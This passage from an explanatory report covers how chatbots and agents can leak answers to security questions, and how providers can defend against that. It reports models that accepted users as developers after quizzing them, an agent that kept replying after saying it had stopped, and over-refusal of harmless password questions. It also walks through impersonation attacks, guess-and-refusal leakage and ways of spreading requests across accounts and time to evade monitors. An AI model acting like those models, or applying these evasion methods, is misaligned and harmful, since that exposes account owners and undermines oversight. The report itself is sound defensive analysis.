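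Goel and colleagues tested older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, and newer ones may be more robust. But banks and other verifiers are likely to want this kind of fine-tuning for their support assistants, so they should test for privacy again afterwards.

### Enforcing norms outside the model

If models apply norms unreliably, designers can take some decisions away from them. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Privacy Conductor* for organisations whose assistants search internal documents. Someone with authority over policy labels each document with the roles that may receive it. When a user asks the assistant a question, a simple program compares the labels with the user's role and, for sensitive records, checks whether the user is responsible for the patient concerned. The model receives only the documents that pass these checks.

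The program never reads the wording of the request, so a persuasive request can't change its decision. This would have helped with the agent that refused to reveal a Social Security number but forwarded the email containing it, if someone had labelled the email correctly.

Thornton and colleagues also tested whether models could write the labels. On 105 invented clinical documents, seven model configurations chose the right level of sensitivity for 78% to 86% of documents, but the right list of recipients for 23% to 80%. When a model labelled the same documents five times, between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 resulting access decisions changed. Thornton and colleagues conclude that a document's contents don't determine who should receive it, so a more capable model wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate test on US court cases, even the most accurate model allowed 11 of 20 disclosures that US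 health privacy law prohibits.

An outside check works badly if it is another model guessing without the context. Goel and Gurevych had a second model remove inappropriate details from finished messages. This reduced leakage from 37.7% to 10.2%, but the share of messages that contained all the necessary details fell from 63.3% to 22.5%.

A fixed rule is practical for an agent with access to Nora's mailbox, but Thornton and colleagues' design would need a change. Their assistant inherits the permissions of the person it works for, and Nora is allowed to read her own one-time codes. The program would therefore give the assistant the codes, and it can't control what the assistant does with them. A mail provider could instead label messages that contain codes as off limits to the assistant, whoever is asking. In Brave's demonstration, this would have kept the assistant from reading the code that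 the hidden instructions told it to steal.

The approach helps much less when a chatbot searches the open web. Thornton and colleagues assume the system has already verified the requester's role and that everyone acts in good faith. Nobody has labelled the wedding notice or the family tree that names Ruth Calder, and the chatbot can't tell a historian from an impostor by checking a staff list. A provider could still block a few types of information completely, such as Social Security numbers, but a block on maiden names would stop the historian too.

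## Choosing a response: answer, ask, withhold or stop

Since fixed rules can't settle most of these cases, a model has to choose a response to each request. The table lists its options roughly in order of how much they burden an honest user. The last option applies only to agents.

| Response | When it fits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Nothing suggests an identity check | A bare question may still come from a recovery page |
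| Ask what the answer is for | The purpose would change what help is useful | An attacker gives an innocent reason |
| Give general help without the personal fact | The user is facing a check that may be his own | A hint narrows down the answer |
| Point to the official recovery route | The user is locked out, or is helping someone who is | The model gets the steps wrong |
| Refuse | The user has shown that he wants to pass as someone else | The model misreads an honest user, who gets no help |
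| Stop and hand control to the user | An agent meets an identity check during a task | The agent carries on after saying it has stopped |

The choice depends on how likely an attack is and how much harm each mistake would do. Let p be the probability that the user is an attacker, h the harm that withholding the fact from an attacker would prevent, and c the harm that withholding it from an honest user would do. On average, withholding does more good than harm if p × h is greater than (1 − p) × c.

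In the earlier example with invented rates, 1 request in 1,000 was an attack. At that rate, withholding the answer to a bare question makes sense only if the harm it prevents in an attack is more than 999 times the harm it causes a genuine asker. The required ratio falls to about 11 once a detector has flagged the request, and to about 0.6 with an independent second sign. Losing an email account could easily be 11 times as bad as not learning a maiden name. A ratio of 999 is harder to defend, especially if the attacker could find the name in a few minutes anyway, because withholding it would then prevent less harm.

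The middle rows of the table are useful because they reduce c. An owner who gets good advice about recovering her account loses little if the model doesn't also look up her school.

### Asking, redirecting and stopping

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, says a model should never decide whether to refuse by asking what the user wants the answer for. If the user's intent is unclear and no other rule applies, the model should assume good intentions and help.

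This spares honest users from being questioned, and the model loses little information, because an attacker can easily make up a reason. Suppose 98% of honest users and 90% of attackers would give an innocent explanation. If a request had an 8.3% chance of being an attack, as in the flagged group above, an innocent explanation would lower that chance only to 7.6%.

Asking why a user wants something can help the model choose what to offer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a mayor's personal phone number. The model declines but offers the office number, or help finding an official channel if the user explains why he wants to get in touch. The same question would help someone locked out of his own account get recovery advice. If the user instead admits that he is trying to get into someone else's account, the model should give that admission much more weight than it would give an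 innocent explanation.

Pointing someone to the official recovery route helps only if the directions are right. In *Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained*, Prakash, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked a GPT model 900 security questions, then tested Llama and Gemini on questions it had answered imperfectly. The most common error, found 169 times, was wrong or incomplete instructions for using a product. The researchers suspect that models mix up similar procedures, such as different companies' account recovery processes. Current models are probably better at this, but linking to the provider's own help page is still safer than describing its menus from memory.

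OpenAI added principles for agents to the *Model Spec* in September 2025, and two of them support stopping at an identity check. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an agent should act only within the scope its user has agreed to, and should prefer reversible actions. Someone who asks an agent to download an invoice hasn't obviously agreed to a password reset, which could lock the real owner out of the account.

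An agent may be unable to carry out a decision to stop. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, one agent announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but replied again whenever someone new wrote to it, because it had no way to ignore messages. The software that runs an agent should therefore pause the task at an identity check and resume only after the user has dealt with the page.

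### Claims to be the subject or to have her consent

A user can type "I'm Nora" or "Nora said it's fine" whether or not it is true. A pasted message in which Nora seems to give permission doesn't prove that she did, because the user could have written it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* recognises this problem in its rules on political persuasion, which say the model shouldn't tailor persuasion to a user even when he asks for it, because anyone could then get around the rule by posing as the person he wanted to influence.

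Consent is more trustworthy when it arrives through a channel the user doesn't control. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, tested this with three agents that communicated through simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Messenger. One agent shared sensitive information about the person it represented with a second agent, the defender, and a third, the attacker, tried to get it from the defender. Another model read the transcripts and alternated between rewriting the attacker's instructions to make the attack more effective and rewriting the defender's to strengthen the defense.

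Zhang and Yang scored each run by how quickly information leaked. A secret that leaks in the defender's lth action scores 1 − log(l)/log(l + 1), and one that never leaks scores zero. A leak in the first action scores 100% and a leak in the second about 37%. The averages in the table are typically somewhat lower than the share of attacks that succeeded. All three agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini.

| Attacker's method | Defender's instructions | Score in the five original scenarios | Score in 100 other scenarios |
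|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | General advice to protect privacy | 3.4% | 31.2% |
| Invented consent and urgency | General advice to protect privacy | 76.0% | 49.4% |
| Invented consent and urgency | Get explicit confirmation from the subject | 2.5% | 6.5% |
| Message posing as the subject | Get explicit confirmation from the subject | 42.2% | 32.4% |
| Message posing as the subject | Verify each sender and contact the subject if necessary | 7.1% | 4.9% |

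The first score is low in the original scenarios because the researchers chose scenarios where direct requests rarely worked. The attacker used his own email account to send a message of consent that supposedly came from the subject, which Zhang and Yang say would never fool a person. The rule requiring confirmation failed because the defender accepted this message without checking who had sent it.

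The final defence checks the sender at every step and, when in doubt, asks the subject directly. It worked well with the larger GPT-4.1, cutting the score against impersonation from 6.8% to zero. With the smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, the score fell only from 17.1% to 16.1%, probably because that model couldn't reliably follow such detailed instructions. Designers can rely less on the model by comparing sender addresses in ordinary code.

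Zhang and Yang also tried the impersonation on GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser, with a live Outlook account. The agent revealed a mental-health diagnosis in three of five trials. Five trials are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that the weakness exists outside the simulation.

An agent that holds Nora's information can use this defence if it already has an address for her. It shouldn't use an address the requester supplies, and the defence fails if an attacker already controls Nora's mailbox. A chatbot that only searches the web normally has no reliable way to reach her, so it can instead choose a response that would still be acceptable if the user's claim were false. That would allow advice on recovering an account but rule out looking up Nora's school for someone who has pasted in her recovery page.

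### Models that set their own identity test

A model might try to resolve the doubt by quizzing the user. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) tested how five models handled a user who claimed to have helped develop them. All five said at first that they couldn't verify this. Abbas and Xu then asked each model to write questions that would distinguish a real developer from an ordinary user.

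Claude refused because it would have no way to check the answers. ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show knowledge without proving identity, and it concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and the older Llama 3.2 wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, and Qwen welcomed him back to the team. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge.

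Abbas and Xu call this procedure a model-issued pseudo-credential. The same model sets the test, decides what counts as a good answer and announces the result, with no outside evidence of who the user is. Harder questions wouldn't fix this, because a user can get convincing answers from leaked documents, a colleague or another model.

When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral what the user's verified status allowed him to do, both replied that it gave him no extra access. The false verdict would be more dangerous if other software stored "verified" in an agent's memory and later treated it as established. Abbas and Xu recommend letting only an external authentication system create or change such a record. The researchers tested five models with one staged procedure, so the study shows that this failure can happen but not how often.

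In Nora's case, a quiz would have the same flaw as the security question, because an attacker could look up the answers, possibly with the same chatbot in another window. Her email provider at least stored the answer she gave when she signed up, but the chatbot can compare answers only with its training data or what it finds online, so it would accept someone who had read the same pages. If it says which answers were wrong, it also helps an attacker improve the next attempt.

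### How partial answers give the fact away

Suppose the recovery page asks for Nora's town of birth, and the attacker has narrowed it down to Hexham, Kendal, Ripon and Whitby. If he has no reason to prefer one, his first guess has a 25% chance of being right. He asks the chatbot which is most likely, and it says it can't be sure, but Hexham fits best because several of her relatives live there. If such estimates are right 70% of the time, his first guess now has a 70% chance. If the chatbot only rules out two of the towns, his chance still rises from 25% to 50%.

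A refusal can reveal more than an estimate. Suppose the chatbot corrects wrong guesses but declines to discuss the right one, on the grounds that only the right one is private. The attacker suggests Kendal, and the chatbot says Nora wasn't born there. He suggests Hexham, and it says it can't share personal information, so he knows Hexham is right. With four possible towns, he needs at most three guesses. The verifier's limit on attempts doesn't stop him, because he tests his guesses on the chatbot and enters only the right answer on the recovery page.

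If the chatbot also answers questions about groups of options, each reply can halve the list. Ten replies would be enough to pick out one surname from 1,024.

Bayes' rule shows what a safe response requires. For any two towns A and B:

odds of A against B after the reply = odds before the reply × P(reply if A is right) / P(reply if B is right)

The attacker learns nothing from the reply only if the last fraction is 1 for every pair of towns. So for any guess, each possible reply must be as likely when the guess is right as when it is wrong.

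A model leaks information if it responds differently to right and wrong guesses, even inconsistently. Suppose it refuses to discuss 90% of right guesses and 10% of wrong ones. A refusal then multiplies the odds that the guess is right by nine. If the attacker guesses one of four equally likely towns, a refusal raises the odds from 1:3 to 9:3, a probability of 75%. If the attacker repeats the guess in a new conversation and gets a second, independent refusal, the probability rises to about 96%.

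Once a model has decided to withhold a fact, it should respond to right and wrong guesses in the same way and decline to say which option is most likely. This applies to everything the user can see, including links and the length of the reply. For example, if the model says "I found nothing" when there is no page and "I can't share that" when there is one, it reveals whether the page exists. The simplest precaution is to decide before searching, so that the decision can't depend on the results. The model shouldn't give a deliberately false answer, because that would mislead honest users, and an attacker who expected it could rule out that option.

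OpenAI applies similar reasoning to confidential instructions. Its models should avoid confirming or denying that such instructions exist, and shouldn't paraphrase them in ways that would let someone reconstruct them. Its privacy rule doesn't cover how to handle guesses about personal facts.

### What the companies' rules say

Under OpenAI's privacy rule, its models should not provide private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. Whether information is private depends partly on context. For public figures, models should be able to give information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. The rule leaves open whether an ordinary person's primary school is private.

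Under a separate rule, the model should refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would give the same information in another context. In OpenAI's example, the model calculates the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who asks only for the volume, but not for someone who says he wants to buy enough explosives to build it. The answer is the same in both cases, just as Ruth Calder's maiden name is the same for the historian and the stranger at the bank.

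OpenAI makes an exception for material that the user provides. In one example, the model turns an uploaded alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers, but it shouldn't fill in anything missing. The reasoning is that the user already has the information, so reformatting it adds little risk. This is convincing for one directory. But an alumni directory also shows where everyone in it went to school, and someone who uploads hundreds of them may already have the facts but still need a model to extract them without much work.

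These rules come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's notes on the December 2025 and August 2026 updates list no change to the privacy rule. In those notes, OpenAI describes the document as an outline of intended behaviour, so it isn't evidence of how the models behave.

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets rules for users, is dated 12 November 2026, according to the policy tracker ConductAtlas. It forbids collecting or soliciting private information without permission, such as non-public contact details and health data. A maiden name in a public register may not count as private. But the policy also forbids bypassing authentication systems without authorisation and using social engineering to gain unauthorised access, so the stranger at Nora's bank breaks it even if the name is public.

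Anthropic's two rules on compiling information about individuals depend on purpose. The first covers profiles for sale or disclosure to third parties without the person's knowledge and consent, when this serves another prohibited use. The second covers dossiers meant to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm someone. Neither would normally apply to a family historian.

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also forbids users from tracking or monitoring people without their consent and from generating content that facilitates phishing, but neither rule clearly covers a single question about a maiden name. Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* apply to the model's outputs. They aim for Gemini to be as helpful as possible while avoiding outputs that could cause real-world harm. That aim would support refusing an impostor, but it gives a designer no guidance on ambiguous requests.

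Usage rules let a company act against people who break them, but the model still needs guidance on what to say. OpenAI, however, says scams are hard to prevent through model behaviour because they depend on what people do with the output, so it deals with them mainly through measures outside the model.

### The cost of refusing too much

Models may decline legitimate requests (over-refusal) because honest questions about account security can sound suspicious. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, Gemini refused to list the five most common passwords and also refused to give an example of a secure one. Its default safety settings also blocked questions about whether brute force can crack a password and how to scan a computer with a named antivirus program. Llama refused a harmless question only once.

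Those models are now old, and they attempted almost all the questions, so the results don't show how often current models over-refuse. They do show that relying on security vocabulary is risky. A filter that reacts to mentions of passwords, recovery or security questions would block a locked-out owner, who is likely to use those words, and miss an attacker who just asks where Nora went to school.

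Anthropic says that triggering one of its real-time blocks doesn't by itself mean a user has broken the rules. OpenAI gives the example of a user who wants to propose a business partnership and asks for the home addresses, Social Security numbers and other details of a company's employees. OpenAI says the model should withhold the private details but still help the user approach the company, and it counts a flat refusal as an error.

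### Four conversations

In the first conversation, a user pastes in a question from Nora's bank, says he needs to get past it as her and asks for her mother's maiden name. The model doesn't search. It says it can't help him get into another person's account, but that if he is acting for her, the bank can explain how to register as her representative. He asks whether the name is Calder. The model replies that it won't confirm or rule out any name, and it would give the same reply to any other guess. He then says that he is actually Nora. This doesn't cancel what he said earlier, so the model gives the same answer.

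In the second, Nora herself is locked out of her email. She pastes in the recovery page and asks the model to find out which primary school she attended. The model can't tell that she is Nora, so it doesn't look up the school. It explains that the correct answer is whatever she typed when she signed up, which may differ from any public record. It suggests using the phone or backup address on the account, if the page offers either, and checking her password manager for a saved answer. It also links to the provider's recovery instructions.

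Nora says it was either St Anne's or Hill Road and asks which is more likely. The model doesn't choose, but suggests she think about which one she would have called her first school at the time. A direct answer might have been quicker, and some account owners will be annoyed not to get one. But refusing to discuss the lockout would be much worse for them, and the same advice would help an impostor very little.

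The third user, who is tracing the Calder family, asks for Ruth Field's maiden name, the year of her marriage and a source for each. The model finds the wedding notice, answers and links to it. When he says he thought her maiden name was Coulter, the model corrects him, because it has already decided that this fact is fine to share. Helping historians this way carries the risk that an attacker could tell the same story and get the name.

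The historian then asks for the name of Nora's first pet. This has little use in a family tree but is a common security question, so the model asks how it fits into his research. He says he wants to write a short profile of each living relative. The model offers to draft questions he could send to Nora, so she can decide what to share. Its question to him helps it choose useful help but doesn't test his honesty, because it would make the same offer whatever reason he gave.

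In the fourth case, a user asks a browser agent to download last month's electricity bill. The saved login has expired, and the agent lands on a recovery page with a partly hidden email address and a question about the account holder's first school. The agent stops without searching for the school or opening the connected mailbox to look for a one-time code. It tells the user that the site is checking the account holder's identity and hands him control of the browser.

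The user tells the agent to find the answer itself. The agent declines, and the software keeps the task paused while the recovery page is open. If the account is his, he can answer the question or choose another recovery method, and the agent can then fetch the bill. If the account is Nora's, he still has to get past the check without the agent's help.

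## Detecting the pattern across conversations and accounts

An attacker can avoid most signs of misuse through decomposition, which means asking for one fact at a time, each in a new conversation. Liam Youens did much the same when he placed separate orders with Docusearch. A model that sees only one of the requests may be right to answer it, so the provider has to look for the pattern across conversations.

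### How five harmless questions add up

Suppose Nora's bank uses five security questions, and an attacker wants all the answers before he starts. Over nine days, he asks a chatbot each question in a new conversation. He also asks about Tom Reid, a former colleague.

The provider runs two monitors. A single-message filter scans each message separately for signs of an identity check, such as pasted wording. A cumulative monitor records which kinds of security answer the user has requested about each person. It checks this record before the model replies and reacts when the user has requested three kinds about any one person.

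| Day | What the user asks for | Total for Nora | Total for Tom | Single-message filter | Cumulative monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nora's town of birth | 1 | 0 | No reaction | No reaction |
| 2 | Nora's primary school | 2 | 0 | No reaction | No reaction |
| 4 | Tom's secondary school | 2 | 1 | No reaction | No reaction |
| 5 | Nora's mother's maiden name | 3 | 1 | No reaction | Reacts |
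| 7 | Nora's first pet | 4 | 1 | No reaction | Reacts |
| 8 | The street where Nora grew up | 5 | 1 | No reaction | Reacts |
| 9 | How to enter the school on the bank's form, which he pastes in | 5 | 1 | Reacts | Reacts |

The filter reacts only on day 9, when the attacker could already have all five answers. The cumulative monitor reacts on day 5. If the model then withholds security answers about Nora, the attacker has only two of the five. If a bank asks one of the five questions at random, he has a 40% chance of being able to answer it. If it asks two, he has a 10% chance of being able to answer both.

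A real monitor would sometimes miss a relevant question. If it detects each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it has a 73% chance of reacting by the third question about Nora, 95% by the fourth and 99% by the fifth.

The monitor can't help if one answer is enough to pass the check, as it was on Nora's email recovery page. An attacker who wants the same fact about thousands of people does leave a pattern, but the provider has to count people instead of facts to see it. Family historians and reunion organisers would also have high counts of both people and facts. Since innocent users probably far outnumber attackers, a high count is a reason for the model to be more careful, but not for an automatic ban.

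### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers have tested cumulative monitors mainly on other harms. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) sought questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models get wrong. Of 4,800 candidates written by GPT-4.1, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions passed every filter. A weak model without safeguards then split each question into harmless-looking parts, put them to a stronger model and combined the replies. The weak model got 50.6% of the biology questions right this way, compared with 1.3% for GPT-5, which refused most of them when asked directly.

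To test detection, Brown and colleagues simulated users with between 10 and 400 past messages. Their monitor kept each user's 30 most suspicious messages and had a model judge the user from those. It did better than a monitor that kept only the latest messages, because an attacker could push harmful questions out of a short history by asking harmless ones. But harmless filler still caused the monitor that kept the most suspicious messages to flag many more innocent users.

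A monitor can also store a checklist instead of the messages themselves. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested nine models on two harmful tasks, phishing and making an incendiary device, and counted an attack as successful if it obtained at least half of what the task required. Attacks succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task was in one message, 26% when it was split over several messages in one conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own conversation. Using separate conversations made little difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4.

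Their detector, Magnet, starts from an expert-written list of the components each attack needs. After every conversation, a model reads the assistant's replies and marks which components they contain. Magnet adds these yes-or-no marks to the user's record and flags the user once the record covers a set share of any attack's components. Repeated or irrelevant conversations add no marks. A false excuse can't directly change the record, because the detector ignores what the user wrote.

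In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 transcripts of agents at work to test whether monitors react in time. In the decomposition attacks, the user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. The researchers marked a "harm window" in each attack, from the agent's first harmful commitment to the step that achieves the attacker's goal. They then tested 17 monitor configurations, allowing each to flag at most 10% of the harmless transcripts.

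The table compares monitors with and without access to earlier material. AUC is the probability that a monitor ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Measure | Without history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, Llama-3-70B | AUC | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Isak and Dressman, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Attacks caught | 44.6% | 75.0% |
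| Pramod and colleagues, Gemma 4 | Attacks caught | 78.4% | 94.3% |

History helped in all three tests, though how much depended on the model. With a smaller model that Brown and colleagues trained for the task, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The test by Pramod and colleagues used history from a single transcript, so it doesn't show how well a monitor would connect separate conversations.

Catching an attack eventually is also easier than catching it at the right moment. When Pramod and colleagues told monitors to judge the agent's actions, the monitors raised their first flag inside the harm window in only 33% to 50% of decomposition attacks. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. With most models, these monitors also flagged 28% to 48% of conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

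### What carries over to security answers

Nobody appears to have tested a cumulative monitor on security answers. Magnet's phishing task comes closest, because it begins with a search for a named person's email address, but the scoring didn't count that step. Using history is probably an advantage here too, because the evidence is again spread over several requests, but the percentages don't carry over to security answers.

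A checklist should be easier to write for security questions than for most attacks. Verifiers reuse a small set of questions, such as those about birthplaces, schools and maiden names, so a provider can list them in advance. It can't do this for personal challenge questions, which people make up on the spot.

The provider would also need a separate checklist for each subject, whereas Magnet keeps one for each user. With only one checklist per user, a person who asked for a different fact about each of five relatives would look the same as the man collecting five facts about Nora.

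Individual messages are probably less informative here than in these tests, because a question about Nora's first cat doesn't suggest that a bank is involved, while part of a question about a dangerous virus is still about biology. The monitor would have to rely almost entirely on the combination of messages.

Here too, a monitor can act too early or too late. Reacting to the first question about Nora will obstruct everyone who is curious about an old classmate. But once the attacker has an answer such as a maiden name, the model can't take it back, and the monitor can at best help someone warn the bank.

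### The North Korean IT workers

The best documented case of people passing live questions to a model comes from job interviews. North Korean IT workers use false identities to get remote jobs abroad, and their pay helps fund the country's nuclear and missile programmes. Eleven countries warned about these workers in a joint alert on 31 July 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Multiple governments issue joint alert on North Korean IT workers* lists the United States, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom among the eleven.

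*Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025), one of two OpenAI case studies with that main title, described accounts that had invented job applicants and people to act as their references. People posing as the applicants appeared to use OpenAI's models during interviews to answer technical and behavioural questions. After apparently getting the jobs, they used the models to write code and make up excuses for avoiding video calls.

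OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* case study (June 2025) reported that users uploaded CVs and had the models answer interview questions in real time. Some users seemed to run the operation, while others seemed to be contractors who completed applications for the operators.

Anthropic (2025) found similar activity on Claude, including live help with coding tests. About 10% of the use was interview preparation, and around 80% was consistent with someone who already had the job. In one of the report's simulated prompts, the user asks whether the University of Manchester has computer science, and in another, the user lists a master's degree in software engineering from there. Neither prompt would be suspicious alone, but someone with that degree would probably already know whether the university teaches computer science.

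The companies relied heavily on evidence from outside the conversations. Anthropic discovered the accounts through public reporting and found more through privately shared threat intelligence. OpenAI noted that its users behaved like the workers Microsoft and Google had described, but it couldn't determine their nationality or whether the scheme had succeeded. Neither company credits its detection to an automatic monitor that added up harmless requests. Both companies banned the accounts, and OpenAI had banned dozens by February. OpenAI also shared what it had learned with other companies and the authorities, while Anthropic improved its tools for matching activity on Claude with known signs of such operations.

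The bans didn't end the scheme. Mascellino (2026), in *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, reported that the security company Nisos had infiltrated a cell that used AI in interviews. The cell had a US "laptop farm", where accomplices keep employers' laptops for the workers to control from abroad. Microsoft tracks the workers as Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet (*AI as tradecraft*, 2026). IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026) reports that by October 2026, Microsoft judged that both groups had built AI into their whole workflow, though people still directed the operations.

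An interview has the structure of a relay attack, with the employer as the verifier, so the case shows that people repeatedly relay questions to a model while a verifier waits.

However, an interviewer who asks about a difficult project has no stored answer to compare the reply with. Any competent answer that fits the CV will do, so the model can invent one without searching for anything. Nora's bank accepts only the maiden name it has on file, so a plausible invented name will probably fail. A false interview answer harms the employer it deceives, and the applicant it describes may not exist, whereas a correct maiden name harms a real person by letting someone else into their account.

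The two cases are more alike when a worker borrows a real identity. OpenAI found that the operators tried to recruit people to lend their identities so that applicants could pass background checks. If an employer then asked about the real person's former addresses, the worker would face the same kind of question as the man at Nora's bank.

The workers also left far more evidence than Nora's attacker would. They used models for CVs, applications, interviews and daily work, and OpenAI points out that this exposed each stage of the operation. An attacker who asks for five facts about Nora leaves only five short questions. The bans are evidence that, with outside help, providers can find a large operation, but we can infer little from them about how often providers would notice Nora's attacker.

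### Spreading the questions out

A cumulative monitor works only if it can link requests from the same person. In the example, the attacker could divide his five questions among three accounts, asking no more than two from each and staying below the limit of three. If a monitor reacts at the tth question, he can safely ask t − 1 questions from each account, so he needs n/(t − 1) accounts, rounded up, to collect n answers. Raising the limit to spare family historians therefore also reduces the number of accounts an attacker needs.

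Isak and Dressman tested only attackers who kept to one account, and suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. The joint *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), as published by IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists similar signs for job platforms, including several accounts that share an internet address or identity document, and one account that connects from several addresses within a short time. The alert mentions language models as a way to write convincing profiles and messages, but not as a source of live interview answers.

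Investigators can link accounts this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes 16 accounts run by two units linked to Iranian security agencies, and a Chinese surveillance operation whose second group of accounts was discovered through shared infrastructure. But families, universities and customers of the same VPN also share internet addresses. A provider that automatically merged their records would combine questions from people who have never met.

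A provider can also mistake many people for one when a company builds its own app on a model. A genealogy company, for example, may send thousands of customers' questions through a single account, which would look like one person investigating thousands of families. To tell customers apart, the provider would need the company to pass on a separate code for each one, but an attacker who runs his own app could make up those codes.

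Misuse can go undetected even when it all happens in one account. Anthropic acknowledges that in one Chinese surveillance case, Claude complied across many sessions and no safeguard intervened. In another case, an actor linked to Iran used Claude to build and run a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora. Such a tool collects many of the same facts that someone would gather to pass another person's identity checks.

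An attacker can also divide his questions among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reported that the threat actors OpenAI had disrupted increasingly appeared to use several AI models. If one chatbot supplies Nora's school and another her mother's maiden name, neither company has a record of both questions. The companies could compare records, but then each would learn whom the other's customers were asking about. Companies already share intelligence about operations they have investigated, but this is much narrower than comparing customer records.

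Bans and monitoring don't work against an attacker who runs an open-weight model himself. Anthropic banned a user who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform ran on local models, so the ban interrupted his development work but did not affect the system already in use.

### The privacy cost and how to reduce it

To connect five questions about Nora, a provider has to keep a record of whom each user asks about. Most people would be in it for innocent reasons. The record might show that a woman has been looking up her former husband, or that an employee is curious about his manager. Courts could demand it, staff could misuse it and thieves could steal it. Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions" and treat its false alarms as an ethical question.

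Nora also has an interest in the record. If it contains the model's replies, it's a collection of answers to security questions about her and everyone else users have asked about. A thief could then steal those answers without asking a model anything.

The most useful precaution is to store counts instead of content. In the example, the monitor has to record that the user asked for Nora's school, but not which school it was, so five yes-or-no marks are enough. Isak and Dressman designed Magnet's marks for accuracy, but the marks also hold far less information than a monitor that saves suspicious messages. Storing less didn't make detection worse in their test. Magnet caught 75.0% of the attacks, while a monitor that selected the 20 most suspicious messages caught 72.0%. After the researchers flooded the history with 25 copies of one attack conversation, Magnet caught 66% of a separate sample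 and the other monitor caught 43%.

The provider can also avoid storing Nora's name by replacing it with a code computed from the name and a secret key, which it keeps somewhere else. If the code depended on the name alone, a thief who knew the method could compute the code for every name in a phone book and look for matches. However, codes match only if the names do. "Nora Field", "Nora J. Field" and "my old neighbour Nora" would produce three codes, and two women called Nora Field would share one. A model could work out who the user means before the provider computes the code, but it would have to process more personal information.

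Short retention limits the damage from theft or misuse, but it lets a patient attacker evade the monitor. Suppose the provider deletes each mark after 30 days and keeps the limit of three. The attacker can ask two questions now, two next month and one the month after. He has all five answers in a little over two months, and they are still useful because Nora's school and her mother's maiden name never change. Magnet keeps its marks permanently for this reason, but permanent retention is harder to justify for a record of whom people ask about.

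A provider could compromise by deleting the marks about each subject after a few weeks but keeping a monthly count of how many different people the user had asked about, with no codes or names. This count would miss the patient man interested only in Nora, but it could still reveal someone working slowly through thousands of targets.

Counts also leave out the evidence that would clear an innocent user. Five marks look the same whether the user wants to get into Nora's bank account or is writing a family history, so a provider shouldn't ban anyone on the marks alone. It can let the model answer further questions about that subject more cautiously, and let a human reviewer read the conversations only when it has other evidence, such as a pasted recovery page or a report from the bank.

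## Testing whether a model gives these answers away

A provider with rules for these requests still needs to test whether its model follows them. Journalists and privacy researchers have asked chatbots for home addresses, and AI companies publish some related results in system cards, the reports that describe a new model's testing. Designers of a new test can adapt parts of these earlier ones, though none of them measures whether a user could pass someone else's identity check.

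### What the existing tests show

For *Dear Chatbots*, an article for the US privacy group EPIC, Sherman (2026) asked four chatbots whether they could provide someone's home address. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused. But Sherman didn't name anyone, so the models had no address to give. Their refusals don't show what they would have done with a name and a search tool.

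Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address. Both described public records and data brokers. Gemini also named several people-search sites, while ChatGPT named some only when he asked for a list of ten. He considers ChatGPT's response slightly better because it required an extra step, though he accepts that a search engine would also lead people to these sites.

In December 2025, the technology site Futurism gave xAI's chatbot Grok the real names of 33 people who weren't public figures and asked for their addresses. According to Sherman, Grok returned correct, current home addresses for at least ten of them and current work addresses for four others. Futurism found that Grok cross-referenced people-search databases with social media profiles, workplace websites and school records.

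Ten out of 33 is 30%, but with such a small sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 47%, even if Futurism had chosen the names at random. The test also had no innocent requests for comparison, so it can't show whether Grok distinguishes an old friend from a stalker. A chatbot that refuses to give out addresses may still give out schools and pets' names.

Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with both harmful and harmless requests from the same 16 policy areas, in seven languages. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, 94.67% of the replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused none of the harmless requests. In the claude.ai app, which has a system prompt, 99.53% of the replies to harmful requests were harmless, and the model refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. These totals cover all 16 areas, and most of the model's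 decline from Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, so they are weak evidence of how the model handles personal facts.

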